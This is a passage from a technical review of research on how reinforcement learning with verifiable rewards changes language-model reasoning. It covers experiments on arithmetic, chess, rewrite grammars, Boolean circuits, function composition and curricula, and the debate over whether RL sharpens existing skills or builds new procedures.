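Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, it solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20 operations.

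On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whatever the training problems. This looks like sharpening, though pass@128 already had almost no room to rise. Beyond that range, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent, both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond what the model could do.

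The rarity of success explains much of this. If a problem has a pass@128 of 50 percent, a single attempt succeeds about 0.54 percent of the time. A group of six rollouts then contains a success about 3 percent of the time, so 200,000 such problems would give about 6,400 groups to learn from. If a single attempt succeeded one time in a million, only about one group would contain a success. Problems of 11 to 14 operations also served as a step towards longer ones.

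Zhang and colleagues think this explains why researchers have disagreed about RL. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, where the base model already scored well when given many attempts. Studies that found larger gains often used artificial tasks that pretraining had covered little. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

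The gains are real when measured by pass@k, but they do not show a new way of reasoning. A problem with 15 operations requires the same kinds of steps as one with 10, but more of them and in new arrangements.

When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded correct intermediate steps, pass@1 on the problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 percent. The program that generated the problems could check these steps because it had a record of how the quantities were related.

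### A context the model has rarely seen

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL could help models apply reasoning learned in one context to another. They pretrained models on problems with 2 to 20 operations in context A, plus a small share of two-operation problems in context B. They then ran RL on equal numbers of problems from both contexts, with 2 to 20 operations in each.

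When context B made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, the models did not learn to solve harder problems in that context through reinforcement learning. When it made up 1 percent, they could solve context B problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 percent. The context B examples in pretraining included only the simplest problems, but reinforcement learning could build on them because the models had learned longer reasoning in context A.

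The models could have done this by reusing patterns from context A. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared the networks of steps in correct context B solutions with those in context A. Shorter solutions mostly resembled context A, while longer ones were less similar, especially when the models had seen enough of context B in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the lower similarity as a sign of new structures. But longer problems also have many more possible networks, so their solutions would probably be less similar even without new structures.

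The model may also have failed at low exposure because it did not know how to write about a context it had hardly seen, even if it knew the arithmetic. The experiment shows that reward could not make up for too little exposure, but not whether the model lacked the reasoning or was unfamiliar with the language.

### Mid-training as preparation

Developers can also fill a gap in pretraining before they start RL. To compare mid-training with RL, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the same amount of computation and used it for mid-training, RL, or a mix of the two. Both kinds of training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the mid-training text consisted of complete worked solutions.

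On problems with 11 to 14 operations, training worked better when all or most of the computation went to mid-training than when all or most went to RL. Using 20 percent of the computation for RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, a shorter period of mid-training worked better, with most of the computation then going to RL. Across these harder problems, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent.

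Worked solutions are an efficient way to teach a model to solve kinds of problems that somebody can already solve. RL was more useful beyond the examples, but it needed a model that could sometimes succeed. Zhang and colleagues connect this with *OctoThinker*, in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning performed comparably to stronger Qwen models after RL. A similar mid-training stage could explain part of the difference between Qwen and Llama on Countdown.

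### Pretraining and reward in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the overall amount of pretraining instead of the share of one kind of problem. They chose chess because a program can judge every move and small models can learn to play reasonably well. Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess.

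The models then learned to reason in chess moves instead of words. Shen and colleagues sampled possible continuations of a game from a pretrained model, arranged them as a tree and wrote out the branches one after another. During supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to write such a tree and then give the solution to a puzzle. GRPO followed, with a reward of 1 only if the model found every correct move.

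The main measure of pretraining quality was the loss on human games outside the training data. Loss is the average negative log probability of the next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Across 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, models with a lower loss tended to solve puzzles more accurately after RL. The rank correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.93 with little RL and −0.99 with the most, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites.

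Shen and colleagues summarize the results with a formula for accuracy after RL:

accuracy = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on RL. f gives the accuracy at a reference amount of RL, C_ref, and g is the gain from ten times as much RL. This gain was larger for models pretrained on more tokens and, to a lesser extent, for larger models. More RL therefore tended to widen the gap between well-prepared and poorly prepared models.

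The formula also predicted runs not used to fit it, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. For the largest model size, the error was about 5 points when all runs of that size were left out of the fit. The formula applies only while accuracy is still rising steadily. For the 20-million-parameter models, whose longest runs began to level off, Shen and colleagues estimated how accurate each could become with unlimited RL. The estimates ranged from 12 to 47 percent and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss, so in this setting at least, unlimited RL would not have made up for weak pretraining.

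For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation to spend on RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. With a small budget, starting RL earlier did not make up for a weaker starting model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller improvements and RL became a better use of the computation. In the fitted formula, the best share also rises with model size, from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million.

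RL took at least 63 percent of the GPU-hours spent on pretraining and RL for Beam. Even allowing for the bias in measuring by GPU-hours, that is probably a larger share than was best for chess puzzles, but the best split for a general model may be different.

The best split also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Shen and colleagues' figures are for pass@1. For larger models, RL barely changed pass@16 or slightly reduced it, and additional pretraining often helped more than RL did.

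To see why, they examined how RL changed the probability of individual moves in one 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favored. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened some correct moves that had started below 5 percent probability and outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95 percent of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely.

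On some hard puzzles, RL also raised the probability of the model's most likely wrong move, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Even in the puzzle where the correct move became the most likely, a wrong move still had substantial probability.

These were test puzzles, so RL had never rewarded or penalized any move in these positions. Its effects must have carried over from other puzzles, and simple calculations of rare success leave out this transfer. Transfer can help a model find moves that it would rarely have tried, but it can also strengthen a bad move that reward never directly favored.

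RL did more than uniformly sharpen the fine-tuned model. Raising all its move probabilities to the same power and rescaling them explained at most about 17 percent of the change. However, a "nearly absent" chess move is only modestly rare. A position often has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice would give each a probability of about 3 percent. A strategy that a language model almost never writes can be many orders of magnitude rarer.

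After RL, the models considered more and better alternative moves in their reasoning, but did not look further ahead. They still had trouble finding continuations that needed more than five moves.

### How small a seed is enough?

The 1 percent threshold in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is still a lot of data, since 1 percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million. The share that failed, 0.1 percent, would be 10 million tokens, or nearly 5,000 examples even if every problem had filled the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Two-operation problems are short, so the real number was probably much higher.

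In other experiments, less text was enough. Gandhi and colleagues used 8.3 million tokens to prepare Llama, DeepSeek used thousands of examples for R1's cold start, and Kou and colleagues used 512 solutions to teach a small Qwen model to write "Wait,". These models could already read and do arithmetic, and they saw the new material in concentrated form shortly before RL. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' models had to learn context B from examples scattered through pretraining, with no earlier training to build on.

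There is probably no fixed number of examples, or share of the training text, that makes reward work. The model's success rate when RL begins and the number of attempts it will get matter more directly. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a run with as many groups of 16 attempts as R1-Zero's would include about 5,300 groups with a success, if all its problems were equally hard. A short run on a few thousand problems might include only a few dozen. An amount of earlier training that is too small for an academic experiment could therefore be enough for a frontier developer.

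A habit that is very rare before RL can still grow. The word "wait" became common in one of Kou and colleagues' 18 RL runs but stayed rare in the other 17. Having the habit before RL is therefore not enough, because it also has to raise the chance of reward more than the alternatives do.

Pretraining loss cannot show whether a model has a particular seed. In chess, loss predicted average results well because models that were better at prediction in general also played better across many puzzles. But increasing context B from 0.1 to 1 percent of the text determined whether RL could succeed in that context, even though this change would barely affect the average loss on ordinary problems. Two language models with the same loss could likewise differ in their ability to learn one unusual strategy.

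Shen and colleagues ran one direct test of whether their chess results apply to language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mostly mathematical text, saved versions after 10 to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted higher accuracy after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the general pattern, but they caution against using the chess measurements to predict how language models behave.

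Zhang and colleagues' threshold is even less likely to carry over unchanged. Their models had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and were trained only on arithmetic problems. A large model has also been trained on text about schools, zoos and much else, which it can draw on when given an unfamiliar kind of word problem. It might therefore need a far smaller share of direct examples, or none. But related text may help little with a strategy if the training data contains nothing closely similar to it. For R1-Zero, ordinary large-scale pretraining supplied enough for reward to work on competition mathematics, a subject people had written about extensively.

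## Can reward build new procedures out of familiar pieces?

A model can know every step of a solution and still almost never write the whole solution. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it gets all five right about 0.24 percent of the time, assuming the steps are independent. If RL raises the rate per step to 70 percent, the model solves the whole problem about 17 percent of the time. A model can therefore solve many more problems just by doing the same steps more reliably. Showing that RL built a new procedure is harder, because researchers have to know what the model had learned before RL and which procedures it uses afterwards.

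Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe could do both in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew every rule it had seen. They then gave it problems too long to solve by applying those rules one at a time.

### Rewriting words under a token limit

The language has 20 letters and rules that can expand a letter into a string of two to six letters. No two rules produce the same string, so a rule can also run backwards and contract a string into one letter. For example, if *a* can expand into *bc* and *c* into *ae*, then *a* can become *bc*, which can become *bae*. The pretraining text consisted of random, goalless series of such steps, with one rule per line.

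To make a problem for RL, the researchers expanded a letter several times into a word. They gave the model both the word and the letter, and the model had to write a chain of rewrites leading from the word back to the letter. It earned a reward of 1 if each line began with the word that ended the previous line and the last line ended with the original letter. The checker did not test whether the rewrites followed the rules.

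Responses were limited to 256 tokens. Each line contains the whole word before and after the change, so a long solution uses up the limit quickly. A solution with one rule per line fits at Difficulty 1 but not at higher difficulties, where even a model that applied each rule correctly would fail.

Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted the contractions that the model wrote into four kinds. The examples use the two rules above.

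| Rewrite | Example | Why it is valid or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | *ae* → *c* | Applies one rule |
| Macro | *bae* → *a* | Applies several rules in a row, each using the result of the last |
| Parallel | *aebc* → *ca* | Applies rules to separate parts of the word at once |
| Spurious | *be* → *a* | No sequence of rules allows it |

A primitive solution of *bae* takes two lines. The first contracts *ae* to *c*, turning *bae* into *bc*, and the second contracts *bc* to *a*. The macro goes from *bae* to *a* in one line, without writing *bc*. This step is valid because the two rules together guarantee the result, but no line in the pretraining text combined rules like this.

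### From single steps to compressed ones

On each of the two hardest levels, the base model failed all 16,384 attempts (1,024 on each of 16 problems), which puts its average success rate there below about 0.02 percent. It failed because the only kind of solution it had learned to write did not fit within the token limit. After GRPO, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

At first, GRPO mainly made the model better at primitive contractions, and the compressed steps appeared late. Macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive steps around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common even later.

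A likely reason for this order is that primitive solutions could earn reward on the easiest problems from the start. Once the model could contract words reliably, a line that happened to skip a step would often still reach the right result, and saving a line could turn failure into success on a problem slightly over the limit. Macros learned there would then make longer problems solvable. The range of difficulties would have worked like the series of combination locks, where each lock adds one new step.

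The macros were also not extremely improbable when they first appeared. During training, the sampler chose each token from the model's five most likely options, so every macro began as a series of individually plausible tokens. But the base model practically never produced complete solutions to the hardest problems.

### What failed attempts add

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to predict them. Both methods used the same problems and sampled four responses to each. Rejection fine-tuning did well early but then leveled off, and the resulting model wrote many invalid shortcuts.

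These shortcuts can survive because a successful response may contain an invalid step. Suppose that n of G responses succeed, and that some feature, such as a particular rewrite, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has one of −√(n/(G − n)). Adding these up over the responses with the feature gives GRPO's total push on it:

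√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The sign of GRPO's push on a feature depends only on whether the feature is more common among successes or failures. Suppose that two of four responses succeed, and that an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The push is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. A valid macro that appears in both successes and neither failure gets a push of +2. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on every line of both successes, including the invalid rewrite.

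With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which helps explain why rejection fine-tuning worked well at first. The researchers attribute the later difference to rejection fine-tuning's repeated copying of small batches. Despite the comparison with failures, the formula would favor an invalid jump straight to the target letter, because that jump would pass the checker every time. GRPO did concentrate on valid steps in this experiment, but the reward did not guarantee that it would.

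### Chains in the pretraining text

The base model had learned more than individual rules, because one contraction sometimes followed another even in the random pretraining text. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested whether RL depended on these chains.

They controlled the text with a weight on contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a probability of 1/4, while a weight of 4 gives it 4/7. A higher weight makes contractions more common and also more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, they made a control text with about the same share of contractions as the text with weight 2, but fewer in a row.

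Models pretrained with higher weights developed macros and parallel contractions earlier and used them more. Models pretrained with low weights never reliably did so. The model pretrained on the control text behaved like one pretrained with weight 1, although it had seen about as many contractions as the model with weight 2.

So although the share of relevant text before RL mattered in the arithmetic experiments with context B, it is only part of what a model needs. In the grammar, RL could compress two steps into one when pretraining had taught the model to do such steps one after the other.

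### Simplifying Boolean circuits

The macro *bae* → *a* always uses the same letters, so the small model could have memorized it as an extra rule. To test for a more general macro, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through operations called gates. One gate, exclusive or (⊕), gives true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. A primitive solution removes these two gates on separate lines, while a macro removes both at once.

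Qwen's pretraining data probably included Boolean algebra, so the researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model what these tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers within 128 tokens. They renamed the variables in every problem so that the model could not reuse a memorized string.

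The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 test circuits when a one-gate-at-a-time solution fitted within the limit. When that solution was too long, the model rarely succeeded, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of the 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 of the 40 that required saving two, 6 of the 40 that required saving three and 4 of the 40 that required saving four. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and an exact check of each line found no invalid steps.

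The researchers then counted how often the model correctly applied each of four simplifications when a circuit allowed it. The supervised fine-tuning examples had demonstrated none of them. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Simplification | Required during RL | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
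| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third simplification is the best evidence that the model had learned a reusable operation, because no training problem had required it. But it is closely related to the first two, since all three remove a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. The last one, absorption, works differently, and the model never used it. Absorption is a standard textbook law that Qwen had very likely seen in ordinary notation, so the model does not seem to have just been recalling Boolean algebra from pretraining. The model's failure to use absorption also shows how little the new procedure had generalized.

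### Combining learned functions

The token limit in these experiments forced the model to compress its steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether RL could teach a model to combine skills without that pressure. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". The model saw the definitions only while it was generating examples for its own fine-tuning, so it later had to remember what each name meant.

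Further training then used either single functions or pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in this further training.

| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

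RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 percent. At that accuracy, applying one function after the other should solve about 81 percent of pairs, but the model solved fewer than 25 percent. In more than half of its failures on three-function problems, it ignored the combination, for example by working out only one of the functions. After RL on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most failures came from getting an individual function wrong. RL on pairs had therefore changed which procedure the model followed.

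The trained model's lead also grew with more attempts, unlike in the crossing curves. On problems with five functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

The habit of combining steps carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of Countdown as well as the string functions, then used RL only on strings. Its accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 percent. A model given the same RL without having learned the Countdown skills failed completely.

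However, Llama's pretraining text already included code with nested function calls. Before RL, Llama had trained on about 116,000 responses that each worked out a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL on pairs of functions might then have restored a procedure learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a similar objection, that in a large pretrained model it is hard to tell new combinations from stronger versions of old ones. Their experiment with Qwen has this problem too, but the grammar experiment does not.

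### Better pieces without new combinations

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO on single operations in four artificial number and symbol systems. In one system, letters stand for digits in base 7, so FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back. Adding them gives 30 steps back, or BACK(ec). The test problems required two to five operations in a row, which the models had never practiced during RL.

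Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 percent of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. Accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies individual steps, and that this is enough to give models the ability to solve longer problems.

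Getting better at the individual steps helped here but not in the string experiment, probably because these models already knew how to carry out a sequence of operations. Yuan and colleagues' Llama could apply each function on its own but did not apply one to the result of the other, so it needed practice at combining them.

Whether the gains count as a new ability also depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues use a success rate of 0.24 percent as an example. At that rate, a model would usually fail all of 128 attempts but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92 percent of the time. The training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen lost much less.

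### When combinations are learnable

Training reinforces a correct step only if that step earns more reward than its alternatives. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* measures this advantage by dividing the chance of success when the model chooses a given step by the chance when it chooses anything else. Training makes the step more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below. If the ratio stays clearly above 1 for every correct step, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the solution's length.

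A tiny example shows how a poor starting model can lose this advantage. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model adds two digits. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt and also accepts 2, 2 after a 1. Always writing 1 succeeds every time, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it needs another 2 and the right prompt, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for starting with 1 is therefore

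2p / (1 − p)

This is above 1 only if p is greater than 1/3. If the model starts below that, training leads it to always write 2, and its success rate stays at 50 percent.

In other problems, the correct step has only a tiny advantage. One example is finding the product of an unknown subset of d values, each +1 or −1. A wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time, and including one correct value helps only if all the other choices are right. For a model that starts by guessing, the ratio exceeds 1 by 1/2^(d−1), which is about 0.002 for ten values and about two billionths for 30. Learning can therefore take exponentially long.

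The favorable result counts updates, and each update uses only successful responses. The model keeps sampling until it gets them, but the count excludes the failures. On a combination lock, every correct dial has an enormous advantage, yet the model still fails exponentially many times. The theory also assumes that the model has a fixed set of skills and that training only changes which one it picks, so the theory can explain new combinations of skills but not new skills.

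In several experiments, the obstacle seems to have been reaching a first success. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Qwen model to solve individual arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols. They then ran RL on chains of three to five of these problems, where each answer fed into the next. The model did not improve at all, although it could solve the problems separately. When the fine-tuning had also included chains of two, RL produced large gains on the longer chains.

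They note that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. The training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues used pairs, which their starting model could already solve given many attempts, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL on chains of at least three.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar gap with chains of four string functions. A model trained with RL alone stayed below 3 percent accuracy. After initial supervised training on combinations, the model started at 40 to 48 percent, and RL raised this to between 50 and 61 percent with half as much training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concludes that a model needs few examples of combinations once it has learned the separate skills.

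Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, recommends checking before RL whether the model can carry out each piece separately and whether it can produce a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. In Qu's experiments, some models could do every piece reliably but did not improve with RL, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the pieces fixed this.

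Chaining operations is also easier than merging the results of separate branches. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations with RL on whole tasks, such as making a series of changes to a list. Training on single operations rarely helped with whole tasks, while training on whole tasks usually helped with both. The gap between the two methods was largest when the model had to work on separate branches and merge the results. Models trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the merged tasks quickly fell to almost zero as the problems got longer.

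### The case for sharpening

Nearly all of these results are compatible with the view that RL mainly sharpens what a model already has. The pieces were there before RL, and the researchers designed the tasks so that the pieces would fit together. Unlike most mathematical problems, the grammar allows any series of valid contractions to become a valid macro, and the token limit guarantees that the macro will be useful.

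Another experiment, in *Select and Improve*, supports this view. Its arithmetic problems required finding either the result of several operations or an unknown starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind, and working backwards from the result suits the second. When a model had learned both methods, RL raised its accuracy from 47.0 to 95.7 percent, mostly by teaching it which method to use for which problem. A model that had learned only the forward method never discovered working backwards, and its accuracy on problems with an unknown starting number stayed at about 11 percent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new ways of reasoning in any of their runs.

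*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using programs that transform colored grids. After supervised training on one-step programs, GRPO solved none of the problems that required two steps. Supervised examples helped only if they needed both steps. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally does not, because a single rotation gives the same result. With 250 suitable examples, the success rate in 64 attempts rose from 0 to 33.6 percent without RL. Adding RL raised it by about 2 points, but this benefit disappeared at 256 attempts. The success rate on programs with three or four steps did not improve.

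The evidence from mathematics and programming is mixed. In *OMEGA (2025)*, models that had become good at two separate mathematical skills through RL usually failed when a problem needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe (2025)* found that models could combine programming skills they had learned separately. Both papers report near-zero accuracy on most problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

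But sharpening does not describe the grammar experiment well. The base model had not solved any of the hardest problems in more than 32,000 attempts, and the token limit prevented it from solving them by doing its usual steps more reliably. Macros had a small positive probability from the start, but so does every permitted response, so this cannot distinguish sharpening from discovery.

### What was new

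RL clearly produced new answers, in the practical sense that trained models solved problems in 16 attempts that their starting models could not solve in 1,024. This is only weak evidence about how the trained models reason, because many new answers in Wang and colleagues' work came from better single steps.

The written solutions were also new, because they contained kinds of lines that had not appeared in pretraining or in the supervised examples. Each valid line can still be broken down into familiar rules, so a person who knows those rules can check it.

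Whether a model has a new procedure depends on how far the change carries over to other problems. The grammar results don't show this, because the macros could be memorized strings. The Boolean macros worked with new variables and in one case that training had never required, but not for absorption. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL-trained models could build Countdown expressions with structures absent from their training, though they remained weak on those nested to the right, such as 9 − (7 − (5 − 4)). The models in these two studies learned reusable procedures, but the procedures did not generalize far beyond the problems used in training.

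The trained models wrote in the same notation as before and only left out intermediate results. When a model writes *bae* → *a*, the word *bc* no longer appears in its response. The network has either computed that step internally or stored the result, and we can't tell which from the text.

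## How far can many small steps carry a model?

In the grammar experiment, macros appeared late, after training on easier problems had made the model reliable at single contractions. RL samples each batch of rollouts from the latest policy, so it can later find strategies that were out of reach at the start of training.

Suppose a strategy requires six changes in how a model reasons, and each change has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a response once the earlier changes are routine. The base model would make all six in one response with probability 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. Even a run with Beam's 100 million rollouts would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of containing such a response.

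A model that learns the changes one at a time avoids those odds. If a change has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a rollout, about 15 percent of groups of 16 rollouts will contain it. In the simple model with one adjustable number θ, raising a probability from 1 to 99 percent takes about 216 steps. Learning six changes in a row would take about 1,300 steps, after which the model would use the full strategy 94 percent of the time. If it had to learn all six at once, starting from a probability of one in a trillion, it would take about a trillion steps to reach 50 percent.

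Even sharpening can have this effect. Suppose a response appears 1 percent of the time, and training makes it common. A variation found in 1 percent of those responses then goes from one in 10,000 attempts to about one in 100, and its chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts rises from 2.5 to 92 percent. If this happened often, trained models would regularly solve problems that their base models had failed in hundreds of attempts. The crossing curves suggest that this is uncommon in ordinary mathematics.

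The argument works only if every intermediate stage earns reward, so each change must raise the chance of success by itself, before the later changes exist. If the checker gives reward only when all six changes are present, training does not favor a response with just one of them, and the chance of success is again one in a trillion. The argument therefore does not contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples. Their proof covers algorithms that sample from every retrained version of the model, but in their setting no rewarded stages lead to the hidden response.

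### When a stage earns nothing

*What Can You Do When You* (2025) tested several methods on a graph search task that the base model never solved. Some rewarded intermediate steps, some encouraged variety, and some tried to better identify which steps deserved credit, but none got training started. This is probably because many such methods estimate the value of a step from the successes that follow it, and there were no successes. When easier examples were added to the training set, the model started learning and eventually solved the original task.

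*RL Grokking Recipe* warns that some hard programming problems have no natural series of easier problems leading up to them, and that loosely related problems may not help. It also finds that success on a hard problem can come suddenly, after hundreds or thousands of training steps. In a large mixed collection, perhaps no single problem will get that many attempts.

More often, a model earns reward on some problems and not on others. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), a model looked for small targets in large, cluttered images. Its accuracy on the hardest test images rose from 42.5 to 53.8 percent in the first ten steps of RL, but had fallen to 50.0 percent by step 200. During the first 50 steps, 44.1 percent of the groups of rollouts contained no correct answer, and the paper attributes the plateau to this lack of reward. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a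 model keeps sharpening its responses to easy problems but stops learning on hard ones.

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) shows that a model's average accuracy can rise while it still fails most hard problems. During RL on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 rose steadily. Noukhovitch grouped the problems by how well the model had done on them before training. It had failed the hard ones in all 32 attempts, solved the medium ones 3.8 percent of the time, and solved the easy ones 22.7 percent of the time. Most of the improvement came from the easy problems. At the end of training, the model still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts.

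Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, and the simple model of training predicts it. The slope p(1 − p) is about 0.18 for the easy problems, 0.04 for the medium ones and close to zero for any that the model almost never solves. But 32 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 9 percent, so some of the "hard" problems may have been no harder than the medium ones. Noukhovitch proposes a method called Never Give Up to counter the effect on hard problems in mathematics and programming.

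Even when a model earns some reward, it may not learn the next step. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that many hard examples stayed unlearnable even when some rollouts were correct, and that existing optimization and sampling techniques did not fix this. A series of small steps would stop at such an example, just as it would at one where no rollout earned reward.

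### Supplying the missing stages

A curriculum orders problems by difficulty so that learning one level makes the next learnable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a curriculum let small models solve problems they had failed to solve in up to 256 attempts. Models trained on the curriculum also did better on a difficulty level it left out than models trained directly on that level with GRPO.

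Another approach is to change the prompt. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a hint when all the model's rollouts for a problem fail. The best hints mention the core knowledge needed without giving the answer or detailed steps. The model's own hints helped, but hints from a stronger model worked better. With a hint, the model may succeed often enough for GRPO to reinforce the correct rollouts, but it then has to apply what it learned to problems without hints.

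Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a curriculum around the limits that repeated sampling reveals. They ran three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Sample up to 256 responses to every training problem, repeat this with three random seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. Pick 20 problems for a teacher model to solve. Ten are problems that the model solves only after slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten are just beyond what it can solve in 256.
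3. Fine-tune the model briefly on the teacher's solutions.
4. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes both hard ones and enough solvable ones to earn reward.

The next round sorts the problems again with the updated model, so the curriculum follows the limit as it moves.

Cai and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they could solve before, leaving 350 unsolved.

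These gains are much larger than in most repeated-sampling studies, but it is unclear how much of them came from reward. Each round also included solutions from a teacher, and the comparison with ordinary RLVR does not separate their effect from that of reward. Even sixty solutions could have mattered, because the cold-start experiments showed that a little text can change a model's habits considerably. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum at 256 attempts on both AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

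Some starting scores were also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved only 15.2 percent of MATH-500 in one attempt. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that when smaller reasoning models finished a MATH-500 response within about 16,000 tokens, the response was correct 85 to 91 percent of the time. Many of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses therefore probably hit a length limit or put the answer where the checker missed it. Learning to finish on time or to format answers correctly would raise pass@256 without any new reasoning.

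Yang also tested whether supplied knowledge lasts. In a small RL run on an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang tried five ways of providing the physical setup of problems that the model almost never solved. The extra information changed the model during training, but its results on new problems were not measurably better than with ordinary RL. Help can therefore let a model solve a particular problem without teaching it a step that it can use on others.

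### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

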